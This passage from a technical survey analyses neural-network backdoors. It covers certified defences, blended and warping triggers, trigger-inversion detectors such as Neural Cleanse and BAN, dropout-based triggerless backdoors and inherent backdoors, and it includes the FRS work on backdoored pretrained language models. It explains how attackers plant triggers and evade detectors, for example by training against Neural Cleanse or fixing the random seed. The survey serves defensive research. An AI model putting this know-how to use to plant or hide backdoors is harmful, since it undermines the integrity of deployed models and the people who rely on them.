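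Pr[outcome before the change] ≤ e^ε × Pr[outcome after the change] + δ

Privacy researchers use this to show that a model reveals little about any one person's data, but it also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the data. If a system gives the right label with probability 0.8, and the attacker's changes correspond to ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the system still gives that label with probability at least e^(−0.2) × (0.8 − 0.01), or about 0.65. Because this is more than half, the attacker can't change the label.

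The new method numerically combines the separate limits for random training and for noise on the test input into one limit for the whole system. It works with both partition voting and DP-SGD, a training method that restricts each example's effect on the weights and adds noise. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, produced certificates in both cases.

### A detector with a guarantee

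*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) certifies a detector instead of a prediction. The detector inspects a trained network and raises an alarm if the network seems to have a backdoor. It needs a small set of clean images but not the training data.

CBD relies on a side effect of backdoors. A practical trigger should still work when the image is slightly noisy, so most images close to a triggered image also get the target label. If the trigger is small, the clean image is close to the triggered one, and some noisy copies of the clean image will get the target label too. CBD measures this effect in three steps:

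1. Take one image from each of the K classes that the network assigns to that class.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each image many times (1,024 in the experiments) and record how often each label comes up.
3. Average the K lists of frequencies and take the largest entry. Xiang and colleagues call this number the local dominant probability.

In a four-class network without a backdoor, the noisy copies mostly keep their original labels, so each label's average is about 0.25. If a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other three classes to label 4, and the copies from class 4 keep their label, the average for label 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

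To decide what counts as high, the user trains up to 100 "shadow" networks on the clean images and computes the same number for each. At a significance level of 5%, CBD raises an alarm if the inspected network's value is higher than those of at least 95 of 100 shadow networks. Because the shadow networks have little training data, a few get unusually high values, so the user may ignore some of the highest values as outliers. Ignoring the top 20 lowers the requirement from 95 shadow networks to 76.

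The guarantee depends on three quantities. Let s be the shadow value that the network has to exceed, and let Δ be the trigger's largest ℓ2 size on the K images. The third quantity, π, is the trigger's robustness to noise. It is the share of noisy copies of a triggered image that get the target label, for whichever of the K images has the lowest share. Going from the triggered image back to the clean one can reduce this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) at worst. If that is still above s, CBD has to raise an alarm. The condition for guaranteed detection is therefore

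Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

With σ = 1, s = 0.5 and π = 0.95, this covers triggers with an ℓ2 size below 1.64, but with π = 0.5 it covers none.

A user can't check the condition for an unknown backdoor, because π and Δ depend on the trigger. If there is no alarm, the user learns only that any backdoor in the network has a trigger that is larger or less robust to noise than the condition requires. This assumes a single trigger and a single target class, since Xiang and colleagues leave out backdoors with several of either.

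The main experiment used 200 backdoored networks, 50 trained on each of four datasets. Each network had a different random pattern as its trigger, with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.75 and an attack success rate of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Backdoored networks detected | Detection guaranteed | False alarms on clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
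| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs, more classes) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are the best results across several noise levels and outlier settings. The guaranteed rates on the first three datasets come from ignoring the top 20% of shadow values. With that setting, the theorem only limits false alarms to about 24%, even with very many shadow networks. It also assumes that clean networks tend to have lower values than shadow networks, which was true on all four datasets. The false alarm rates in the table are well below 24%, but in a separate test on CIFAR-10, 25% of clean networks set off an alarm.

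That separate test used more familiar triggers. CBD detected the BadNets square in 90% of networks on GTSRB, 95% on SVHN and 75% on CIFAR-10. It guaranteed detection in only 15%, 65% and 25%, respectively. Xiang and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the square's large ℓ2 size. For a blended trigger, the guaranteed rates were 35%, 80% and 40%.

CBD can't detect or certify WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly in its own way, because this trigger doesn't withstand noise well. Xiang and colleagues argue that such attacks are easy to stop by other means. When they added noise to the test images and took a majority vote of the predictions, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly with little loss of accuracy.

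CBD's guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, because Δ, π and the local dominant probability all describe how the finished network responds to images. Xiang and colleagues also allow an attacker who controls the whole training process. The theorem therefore covers edited weights too, if the resulting backdoor meets the condition. As with Pham and Sun, though, the evidence for this is the theorem itself. The attacks in the main experiment all poisoned the training data, at rates between 7.8% and 15.3%.

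### Text triggers and edit distance

Counting changes position by position doesn't work well for text, because inserting one word shifts all the words after it. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Damerau–Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) that turns one text into another. Inserting the nonsense word "cf" as a single token into a 20-token review is one edit, or 5% of the text.

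The method, called FRS, is for users who download a pretrained language model that may have a backdoor and fine-tune it on their own clean data. They have no access to the original training data, so they can't add noise to it. FRS instead adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the layers closest to the output during fine-tuning. Afterwards, it adds noise to those weights again to make 20 copies of the model. It then searches each input text for segments that strongly affect the model's output when altered, since these may contain a trigger. It randomises those segments more heavily than the rest of the text and combines the 20 copies' outputs by vote.

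The theorem gives a condition for the vote to match the answer of a model without a backdoor. Suppose the trigger has n tokens and FRS randomises each of them with probability ω. If p is a lower bound on the probability of the correct label, the condition is

p − (1 − ωⁿ) > 0.5

If all 20 copies agree, p is about 0.86 at 95% confidence. For a seven-token trigger, ω must then be at least 0.94, so the guarantee is useful only if the search finds the trigger.

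The theorem also assumes that, on inputs without a trigger, the smoothed model gives the same answers as a model that never had a backdoor. He and colleagues argue that small fine-tuning steps make this approximately true. They also show that, under further assumptions, noise on the weights is approximately equivalent to noise on the data. The certificate is considerably weaker than the others because the user has no clean model to check the main assumption against.

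The reported figures are also hard to accept as guarantees. With 10% of tokens changed, certified accuracy was 78.9% on film reviews, 81.2% on offensive posts and 74.7% on news items. These figures are 4 to 7 percentage points higher than those for TextGuard, an earlier certified method. With 50% of tokens changed, certified accuracy fell to 53.8%, 57.9% and 51.3% respectively.

The 50% figure for news can't hold for every possible edit. If two 40-token items have different topics, replacing the second half of one with the second half of the other produces a text within 20 edits of both originals. A guarantee at 50% for both items would require the model to assign this text both topics, so at most one topic can have items of that length certified at 50%. The dataset has four equally common topics, so the true figure should be far below 51.3%, unless one topic dominates for most text lengths.

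FRS reduced the success of actual attacks more than most alternatives did. With FRS on BERT-base, a small model, attacks succeeded between 18.6% and 45.1% of the time, depending on the attack and the task. Without better support for its assumptions, FRS is probably best treated as an empirical defence.

### Why most of these certificates need a trusted trainer

The table puts the methods in the general form from the start, with triggers F, attacker's budget B and certified object M.

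| Certificate | F | B | M | Who trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Changed pixels in the test image | At most R changes in total to training pixels, training labels and test pixels | Vote of models trained on randomly altered data | Defender |
| RAB | Any pattern, present on the test image in both cases | Patterns added to training images, with a combined ℓ2 size below R | Vote of models trained with Gaussian noise | Defender |
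| Cert-SSBD | As for RAB | As for RAB, but R depends on the fitted noise | Vote of models trained with noise fitted to each image | Defender |
| BagFlip | A limited number of changed features | A limited number of changed training examples | Vote of models trained on random, noisy samples | Defender |
| PECAN | Any trigger up to a chosen size | At most r training examples added or deleted | Vote of models trained on separate parts of the data | Defender |
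| CBD | One trigger, with a size limit that depends on its robustness to noise | Anything, including full control of training | One finished network | Anyone |
| FRS | Edits to a limited share of the tokens | Poisoning before fine-tuning | Vote of noisy copies of a fine-tuned model | Anyone for pretraining, defender for fine-tuning |

Certificates over training data don't cover attacks that edit a model's weights, even though these attacks leave the data unchanged and so have size 0 by RAB's measure, which is within every certified radius. RAB's theorem applies only to models produced by its own training procedure, and the edited model wasn't.

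An outside trainer creates the same problem. A customer who receives 1,000 networks and a certificate can't easily check that the trainer drew the noise at random and trained the networks on the data the customer supplied. The customer could check by retraining all the networks, but would then have little reason to pay for the service. Malicious code in a training library bypasses the proof in a similar way, even if the defender runs the training.

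PECAN's vote count offers some protection against attacks on a network's weights, although Zhang and colleagues don't claim this. The count allows for any vote from a network affected by poisoned data, so the cause of a wrong vote doesn't matter. In the example with 50 networks, "7" would still win if somebody rewrote the weights of any 10 of them. But anyone who can edit 10 networks stored in the same place can probably edit all 50, or change the program that counts the votes.

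CBD doesn't need a trusted trainer, but its condition fails if the trigger is large or stops working under slight noise, and an attacker who controls the weights can try to build such a trigger. An attacker who sends images to the model as files, rather than through a camera, can reproduce a trigger exactly, so the trigger may not need to withstand noise.

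## Triggers spread over the whole input

A whole-input trigger changes all or most of the input, often by so little at each point that people don't notice. Someone who sends images to a model as files can alter every pixel as easily as a few. One simple way to make such a trigger is to mix a second image into the first. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used this method to attack face recognition.

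### Blending in a second image

Let x be the input, t a trigger image of the same size and α the blending weight. The blended image is

x′ = (1 − α)x + αt

With α = 0.2, each pixel keeps 80% of its own value and takes 20% of the trigger's. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as triggers. People noticed the cartoon at a lower α than the noise.

The attacker in the experiments knew neither the network nor the training data and could only add a few labelled images. The training data came from a collection of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Adding 115 blended images was enough for an attack success rate above 80%, even though a prediction counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

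An attacker can use a different blending weight, α, in training and in use. A low α makes the pattern harder for a reviewer to see in the training images, and a higher α in use makes the attack more likely to succeed, as Chen and colleagues found. In one experiment they blended a pair of sunglasses into 57 training images at α = 0.2. When they tested the network on faces with the same sunglasses at full strength, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. A defender who measures the trigger in the training data may therefore underestimate the strength of the trigger the attacker will use.

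Chen and colleagues acknowledge that blending a trigger over the whole image is hard to do in front of a camera. They designed the sunglasses trigger for that situation.

### Fixed and input-specific triggers

Blending changes the image by

x′ − x = α(t − x)

Under a white part of the trigger, blending raises a black pixel by α and leaves a white pixel unchanged. Because the change depends on x, Pham and Sun describe blending as a form of input-specific trigger. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* and *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) class it as static, because t and α are the same for every image.

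The two descriptions are compatible, and a plain patch also fits both. Stamping a white square changes a black pixel by 1 and a white pixel by 0. In practice, though, all stamped images have identical pixels under the patch, while blended images may have no pixel values in common.

A proof like that of Zeng and colleagues considers a single change δ added to every image. Suppose such a proof rules out every shared δ that alters pixels by at most 0.2. Blending with α = 0.2 stays within that limit on each image, but it adds a different δ to each one, so the proof doesn't cover it. A certificate that allows a separate change for each image does cover it.

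Other whole-input triggers differ in what the attacker fixes in advance.

| Trigger | Effect on the image | What the attacker fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | Mixes in a second image | The second image and α |
| Added signal (SIG) | Adds a faint wave pattern | The wave pattern |
| Photo filter | Changes colours and tones | The filter, such as Instagram's "Kelvin" |
| Warping (WaNet) | Bends the image slightly | The warping operation |
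| Quantisation (BppAttack) | Reduces the number of colour levels | The number of levels and the method of rounding |
| Reflection | Adds what looks like a reflection | A way of adding reflections, whose place in the image can be hard to model |
| Sample-specific noise (IAD) | Adds a different pattern to each image | The rule that produces the patterns |
| Semantic trigger | None is needed | A feature that some ordinary inputs already have |

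SIG is closest to a shared δ because it adds the same numbers to every image, except at pixels that reach the limits of the scale. IAD is at the other extreme. Its designers wanted each pattern to work only on its own image, so they tested whether a pattern made for one image also worked on another.

### How large is a blended trigger?

A colour image 32 pixels wide and high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. If the average squared difference between the image and the trigger image is 0.1, the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between them is √(3,072 × 0.1), or about 17.5. Blending with α = 0.2 moves the image a fifth of the way towards the trigger image, so the change has an ℓ2 size of about 3.5. No value changes by more than 0.2, but nearly all of them may change.

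A white 3×3 patch on a black background changes only 27 values, each by 1, so its ℓ2 size is √27, or about 5.2. By this measure, the patch is larger than the image blended over the whole picture when α is below about 0.30.

| Limit on the change | White 3×3 patch | Blend with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 27 values change (ℓ0) | Covered | Not covered |
| ℓ2 size of at most 0.75 | Not covered | Not covered |
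| ℓ2 size of at most 4 | Not covered | Covered |
| No value changes by more than 0.2 (ℓ∞) | Not covered | Covered |

Whether a certificate covers a trigger therefore depends on how size is measured, and a trigger that looks local can be the harder one to cover. The limit of 0.75 is the maximum trigger size in the main experiment on CBD, the certified detector. The blend would stay within that limit only if α were below about 0.043, which would change no value by more than 11 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

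Limits on the training data can be even stricter. RAB adds up the squared changes over all poisoned images, so 115 blended images of this size have a combined ℓ2 size of about 188α. With the radius of 1.28 from the earlier example, α in the training images would have to be below 0.007, which changes each pixel by less than two levels out of 255. A higher α in the test image doesn't matter, because RAB limits only the changes to the training data.

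### Putting a blend into Pham and Sun's verifier

In an appendix, Pham and Sun suggest how to extend their proof from stamped patches to blending. Let Iⱼ be pixel j of an image and tⱼ the unknown trigger pixel that blends into it. The verifier would use

x′ⱼ = (1 − α)Iⱼ + αtⱼ, with 0 ≤ tⱼ ≤ 1

Iⱼ is a known number. If α is also known, the expression is linear in tⱼ, so the existing analysis can start from it. All the images in a set still share the same unknowns. Pham and Sun expect this to add no complexity, but they did not run any experiments with it.

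The proof might be easier for a small blended patch than for a stamped one. With α = 0.2, each pixel under the patch can vary by only 0.2 instead of 1, so the verifier starts from tighter bounds.

The requirement that α be known also looks stricter than necessary. With uⱼ = αtⱼ, the formula becomes

x′ⱼ = Iⱼ − αIⱼ + uⱼ, with 0 ≤ uⱼ ≤ α

This is linear in α and uⱼ together, so α can be one more unknown that all the images share. The user would only have to choose an upper limit for α.

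A trigger that covers the whole image is much harder to handle, and Pham and Sun expect mostly inconclusive results. A rough calculation shows why. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If nine pixels can each vary by 1, the sum can vary by about nine times the average size of a weight. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can each vary by α = 0.2, the sum can vary by about 157 times the average size, a range about 17 times as wide. The two ranges are equal only when α is about 0.011. With the wider range, more neurons have possible inputs that include zero, where the bounds on ReLU are loose.

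The results of Zeng and colleagues also suggest this. Their guarantee for the largest normally trained MNIST network fell to 0% when pixels could change by 8/255, or about 0.03, and blending with α = 0.2 can change a pixel by more than six times that amount. Later verifiers with tighter bounds may do better, but the linear formula does not prevent the loss of precision in deeper layers.

Pham and Sun's method can fail on blending for two reasons. The proof covers the blending trigger only if the formula is modified, and with the modified formula the verifier will probably return UNKNOWN.

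### When the trigger replaces the image

Pham and Sun's definition of a trigger allows a stamp as large as the image. Such a stamp replaces the whole image, so x′ = t for every input. An attacker who wants the label "0" can use any picture that the network classifies as a 0, and the attack works on every input. This is true of every network that recognises zeros, with or without a backdoor. Pham and Sun regard this case as uninteresting and limit the size of the stamp.

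Blending approaches the same problem as α rises. At α = 0.5, blending a 7 into a 1 produces the same picture as blending the 1 into the 7. No classifier can keep the original label in both cases, so a guarantee for every trigger image at α = 0.5 can't hold for both digits. A useful certificate for blending must limit α to well below 0.5.

Pham and Sun also argue that input-specific triggers are often less effective than fixed ones, and say that one example, the reflection attack, is hard to reproduce. Three later attacks succeeded about as often as a fixed patch on networks trained on CIFAR-10. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured attack success rates of 99.37% for WaNet, 97.88% for IAD and 99.93% for BppAttack, compared with 99.41% for a BadNets patch. Clean accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four cases.

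### Semantic triggers and small changes

A semantic trigger might be a rare car colour or a certain combination of words. In one experiment in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the backdoored model rated film reviews as positive if they contained a particular name. The attacker didn't have to change the reviews when the model was in use. However, the attack needed examples with the name during training, which the malicious code made by inserting the name into ordinary reviews.

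Certificates based on a measure of size miss such backdoors because they prove only that a label is stable under small changes to the input, and a backdoor can produce very stable labels. Suppose a model labels every green car as a frog. For a photograph of a green car, a certificate might correctly prove that the label stays "frog" for every change with an ℓ2 size below 1, even though the label is wrong.

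Starting from a photograph of a red car doesn't help either. Repainting the car green might change 1,000 of the 3,072 values by 0.5 each, a change with an ℓ2 size of almost 16. That is three times the ℓ2 size of the white patch and far beyond most certified radii.

A much larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because some small changes should change the label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives the example of adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten "1", which can turn it into a "7". A model whose output provably stayed the same under every change of that size would misclassify some digits.

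Certificates that assume a limit on the number of poisoned training examples can cover semantic triggers. PECAN, for example, limits how many votes those examples can affect. If the trigger is a green car, a photograph of one activates the backdoor without being altered, so the test image counts as unchanged. If the attacker planted the backdoor with no more examples than the certificate allows, the certified prediction is the same as it would be without them. The proof does not cover malicious training code, as in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*.

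### Neural Cleanse and the search for a small mask

Neural Cleanse's search for a small mask is an example of trigger inversion, which looks for an input change that sends many inputs to one label. The defender needs only the finished network and some clean images. For each label y, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

L(F((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the altered images receive label y. The second adds up the values of the mask, multiplied by a constant λ, so that the search prefers small masks. To decide whether the mask for one label is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median.

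Suppose a classifier for 32×32 images has ten labels, and the search finds masks of size about 60 for nine of them. If the tenth label has a backdoor with a 3×3 patch, a mask of size 9 is enough to reach it, which stands out. A blend over the whole image with α = 0.2 corresponds to a mask of 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels, which has a size of about 205. If the search returned this mask, the backdoored label would look less suspicious than the clean ones.

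Neural Cleanse did detect blended triggers in experiments, although that is a good reason to expect it to miss them. Xu and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination of trigger type and architecture, with three architectures in all. The table shows how many of the 60 networks in each row the detectors classified as backdoored.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
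| No backdoor | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 56 | 49 | 59 |
| Blended trigger | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet (warping) | 34 | 55 | 59 |
| IAD (different pattern for each image) | 0 | 44 | 59 |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 9 | 40 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse detected 59 of the 60 blended backdoors without a false alarm. Wang and colleagues reported similar results in *UNICORN*. In one network with a blended backdoor, the trigger that Neural Cleanse found worked on 90.75% of images, almost as many as the 92.40% for a patch. The triggers it found for WaNet and BppAttack worked on only 61.90% and 55.83%.

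A likely explanation is that Neural Cleanse doesn't have to recover the planted trigger. The search can return any pattern that activates the backdoor, and a network trained on a faint image may respond to a small part of that image at full strength. A 5×5 piece has a mask size of only 25, which would still stand out from 60. This explanation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that success rises with α and Wang and colleagues' observation that patterns similar to the planted trigger often activate the backdoor. Neither experiment tests the explanation directly, and the result could differ for fainter blends.

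WaNet warps an image by moving its existing content around, so the effect on a pixel depends on the surrounding pixels. One mask with one pattern can't reproduce that effect on many different images. Searching for a single pattern that works on every image also doesn't match how IAD works, because the attacker trains the network to respond to a different pattern on each image.

Neural Cleanse can also fail on an ordinary patch if the attacker prepares for it. The malicious training code in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* runs Neural Cleanse's search during training to find a mask and a pattern that change the label. It trains the network to label images altered in this way correctly, while keeping the planted trigger effective. In the test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Neural Cleanse found a larger mask for the backdoored network than for a clean one. The trigger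 still worked 99.94% of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Searching beyond pixels with UNICORN

UNICORN extends trigger inversion to changes that are hard to describe pixel by pixel. It assumes that the attacker replaced part of the image in some other representation:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The function φ converts the image into the other representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. φ isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains one neural network to act as φ and another to act as φ⁻¹ while it searches for m and t.

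With so much freedom, the search could change almost any image into almost anything. Wang and colleagues therefore add four restrictions:

- Converting an image and then converting it back must nearly reproduce the original.
- The mask may take up at most about 10% of the new representation.
- The altered image must look similar to the original, with a score above 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity.
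- A small share of the network's internal values, about 10% by default, must be enough to produce the target label even when the rest come from a different image.

The last restriction comes from an observation about backdoored networks. In a network with a patch backdoor, Wang and colleagues kept the internal values most sensitive to the trigger and replaced the others with values from 100 clean images. The network still gave the target label 95.32% of the time. Removing the restriction from the search on one type of network lowered the success rate of the recovered trigger for a blended backdoor from 97.89% to 64.64%.

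With ten clean images per class, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 99.74% of images for blending, 99.95% for WaNet and 99.33% for BppAttack. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse reached between 56% and 91%. UNICORN's search took 2.7 times as long.

Clean networks can also have universal adversarial patterns, so UNICORN classifies a network as backdoored only if a recovered trigger works on more than 90% of images for some label. Wang and colleagues tested detection with this rule on patches, one photo filter and WaNet, but not on blending. It classified 92.5% to 97.5% of networks correctly and wrongly flagged one clean network in 20. In Xu and colleagues' test, it flagged 20 of 60 clean networks.

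The two tests used different networks and possibly different settings, so the difference may not be due to the method alone. But a wider search does have more ways to find a pattern that nobody planted. In Xu and colleagues' test on blending, UNICORN detected four fewer backdoored networks than Neural Cleanse despite its wider search, and raised 20 more false alarms.

### Disturbing the weights with BAN

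BAN makes small changes to the network's weights and biases rather than searching for the trigger in the image. It chooses these changes, which Xu and colleagues call neuron noise, to increase the errors on clean images as much as possible. A weight w becomes (1 + δ)w, where δ has to stay below a set limit. The resulting errors spread over many labels in a clean network, but in a backdoored network many of the misclassified images get the target label, because the changes activate the same path through the network as the trigger.

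The result varied from one run to the next, so Xu and colleagues added another step. Just before the last layer, BAN looks for a small set of internal values that is enough to classify clean images correctly. It removes these values, and the disturbed network classifies the images using the rest. If most images then get the same label, BAN reports a backdoor. The defender doesn't need the training data itself, but does need clean images numbering about 1% of the training set.

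BAN was the most consistent of the three detectors in the table. It flagged at least 55 of the 60 backdoored networks for every trigger and none of the clean ones. Its weakest result was for blending, where it missed five networks and Neural Cleanse missed one.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that also divides a network's internal values into two groups. On one architecture, it flagged all 20 networks with BppAttack but only five of 20 with patches and none of 20 with blended triggers. BTI-DBF had no penalty on the size of the first group, so that group grew to include almost everything (8,118 out of a possible 8,192 for a blended backdoor) and left too little in the second group to find the trigger. When they added a penalty, BTI-DBF flagged all 20 blended backdoors. Methods designed for subtle triggers may therefore need a separate test on simple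 ones.

Blended backdoors were also hard to remove. When Xu and colleagues retrained a network with a blended backdoor on clean images, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 99.99%. The same retraining reduced the success rate of WaNet from 99.37% to 1.10% and that of IAD from 97.88% to 0.46%. When they retrained with BAN's neuron noise, the success rate of the blended trigger fell to 4.10%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.60% to 92.72%.

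They also tested SSDT, an attack designed to avoid detectors of this kind. Its trigger differs between images and works only on images from certain classes. Neural Cleanse flagged none of 20 networks with SSDT, but Xu and colleagues report that BAN could detect them. BAN has no certificate, so an attacker might defeat it by training a network to behave normally under neuron noise.

### Looking for the trigger in the training data

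The variance-based defence from 2025 works on the training set instead of the finished network and doesn't need images known to be clean. It relies on a fixed trigger making poisoned images more alike. A pixel covered by a stamped patch has the same value in every poisoned image, so its variance is 0. Blending in a fixed trigger multiplies each pixel's variance by (1 − α)², which leaves 64% of it for α = 0.2 and 81% for α = 0.1.

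The defence first trains a very simple network on the suspect data. Such a network learns an obvious trigger quickly but classifies ordinary images badly, so the images it classifies most confidently are likely to be poisoned. For each class, the defence takes the 20 images classified most confidently and finds the pixels that affect the prediction most. It keeps those with low variance as a candidate trigger. If stamping this candidate on images from other classes changes their labels often enough, the defence trains a detector for the pattern and uses it to find the poisoned images.

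The variance step should be much less informative when a blend covers the whole image evenly. The method rescales the variances so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If blending multiplies every variance by 0.64, rescaling removes the effect, and the map of low-variance pixels looks the same as it would without the trigger. Detection would then depend on the other steps.

The experiments only partly test this case. One of the six triggers, a large Hello Kitty drawing, spans the whole image, but its background is transparent, so it doesn't change every pixel. The results for blending are F1 scores averaged over all six triggers, with 10% of the training images poisoned and one target class. An F1 score is 100% only if the defence finds every poisoned image and flags no clean one.

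| Blending weight | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.34% | 83.12% |
| 0.2 | 96.85% | 93.62% |
| 0.5 | 98.68% | 98.05% |

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* gives no separate score for the large drawing when blended, but its lowest possible score can be worked out from the averages across all six triggers. Even if the other five had perfect scores, the drawing's score must have been at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2 and at least 60% at α = 0.1. On Tiny ImageNet at α = 0.1, the average is low enough that the defence could have missed the drawing completely. At full strength (α = 1), the scores for the drawing were 99.87% on CIFAR-10 and 99.98% on Tiny ImageNet.

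The defence did worse when the attacker poisoned every class, so that each trigger moved images to the next label. This test used only small triggers. The score was 56.16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Tiny ImageNet at α = 0.1, and 91.68% and 42.55% respectively at α = 0.5.

The poisoning rate of ten per cent was also far higher than an attacker may need. It amounts to 5,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set, while Chen and colleagues' attack used 115 images with a collection of about 600,000. With so few poisoned images, the 20 images with the highest confidence in a class might not be the poisoned ones.

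## Backdoors whose trigger nobody controls

"Uncontrollable backdoor" seems to have no standard definition. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) uses the word "uncontrollable" for universal adversarial perturbations. Each is a single small change, computed for an existing model, that makes the model misclassify many different inputs. The paper calls backdoor triggers "controllable" and these perturbations "fixed but uncontrollable", apparently because an attacker can design a backdoor's trigger, while the form of a universal perturbation depends on the model's weaknesses. But anyone who has computed such a perturbation can add it to an image at will.

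Other definitions give control a larger or smaller role. A formal definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, which *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates, requires it. The planter must have a secret key and a procedure that uses the key to turn an input into a nearby one that gets a different answer. The less strict documentation of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, describes a trigger as most useful if the attacker can control it, but also allows natural triggers that occur at times the attacker knows about. For example, an attacker who uses snow as a trigger can't cause it but can wait for it.

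It helps to separate control over when a backdoor fires, which change to the input fires it, and which output follows.

| Case | When it fires | Which input change fires it | Which output follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted patch | The attacker decides | The attacker chose it | The attacker chose it |
| Random dropout attack | Chance decides, unless the attacker knows the random seed | None is needed | The attacker chose it |
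| Inherent backdoor | Anyone who has found the trigger decides | It depends on the model | The finder picks a label and searches for a trigger |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | Anyone who has computed it decides | It depends on the model | In the basic form, nobody chooses |
| Controlled untargeted backdoor | The attacker decides | The attacker trains a program to produce it | Random, within a set the attacker chose |
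| Alternative trigger | Anyone who has found it decides | It depends on the backdoored model | The original attacker chose it |

### A backdoor that fires at random

In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) planted a backdoor that needs no change to the input. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. The attacker picks one or more target neurons, switches off exactly these neurons for some batches of training images, and trains the network to give every image in them the target label. On the other batches, the network learns the correct labels. The attacker controls the training but doesn't alter the training data.

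The attacker then leaves dropout on in the finished model, at a low rate. If one layer has N target neurons and dropout switches off each neuron with probability R, the backdoor should fire on a query with probability Rᴺ. With one target neuron and R = 0.1%, it should fire on average once in 1,000 queries.

Salem and colleagues report a success rate of almost 100%, but they query the model with the same image up to 5,000 times and count the attack as successful if any answer is the target label. For a single query, the success rate is only about 0.1%. They also measure success on the whole test set, and a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 belong to the target class anyway. The expected success rate after n queries is therefore

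10% + 90% × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

This predicts rates of 45%, 80% and 93% for 500, 1,500 and 2,500 queries, close to the measured rates of about 46%, 80% and 92%. Someone with three attempts at a face-recognition gate would probably fail, but someone who can send thousands of queries to an online service would probably succeed. The backdoor lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and by 1.1 points on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

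An attacker who also sets the model's random seed can regain control over the timing. This attacker can count queries to predict when the backdoor will fire, and needs only one query to use it. The attacker can also stop just before that point, so that the next user's input gets the wrong label.

Certificates that cover input changes up to a certain size don't cover this attack. A change of size zero is within every certified radius, but the proofs assume that a network always gives the same answer to the same input, which isn't true while dropout is on. A user could run Pham and Sun's verifier with dropout off, but the result wouldn't apply to the model in use, which runs with dropout on. CBD, the certified detector, samples a network's answers and could run with dropout on, but its guarantee requires the network to give the target label often on noisy copies of a triggered image. Here the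 label would appear for about one copy in 1,000, too rarely to meet the condition at any trigger size.

Certificates over training data don't help either, because the attacker controls the training.

Salem and colleagues argue that existing defences can't stop the attack because they look for triggers in the input, but they report no tests of this. A user who notices that dropout is on can counter the attack by switching it off. The user could also run the model three times on each input and take the majority answer. If the three runs are independent, the backdoor activates in at least two of them only about three times in a million. But an attacker who controls the random seed could make the runs dependent.

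### Triggers in networks that nobody tampered with

Pham and Sun found working triggers in a network trained on clean data. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, looked for such triggers in 54 public models (40 image classifiers and 14 language models). They found 315, at least one in every model, and call them inherent backdoors.

Their definition has three main conditions. The model must be accurate on normal inputs. A single transformation g must make it give a chosen label to most inputs, or to most inputs of one class. And a person must still classify the transformed inputs as before. A program can't check the last condition directly, so Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on size:

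δ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ limit

Here h converts an input into a representation, and δ measures the distance between two representations. For a patch, h leaves the image unchanged and δ counts the changed pixels. The search starts with the form of a known attack, such as a patch or a photo filter, and optimises the details. It accepts only triggers that are no larger than the planted triggers of the same kind.

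One of these triggers, in an image classifier from the official site of the software library PyTorch, is a patch that covers 0.9% of the image. With the patch added, the classifier gave the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A patch planted as a trigger in another ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image. In a language model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the answer for 90% of the test reviews.

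The table shows average success rates for 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. For each model, Tao and colleagues tried five or six target labels and reported the highest rate.

| Form of trigger | Average success rate in clean models |
|---|---|
| Composite (half of another image) | 99.95% |
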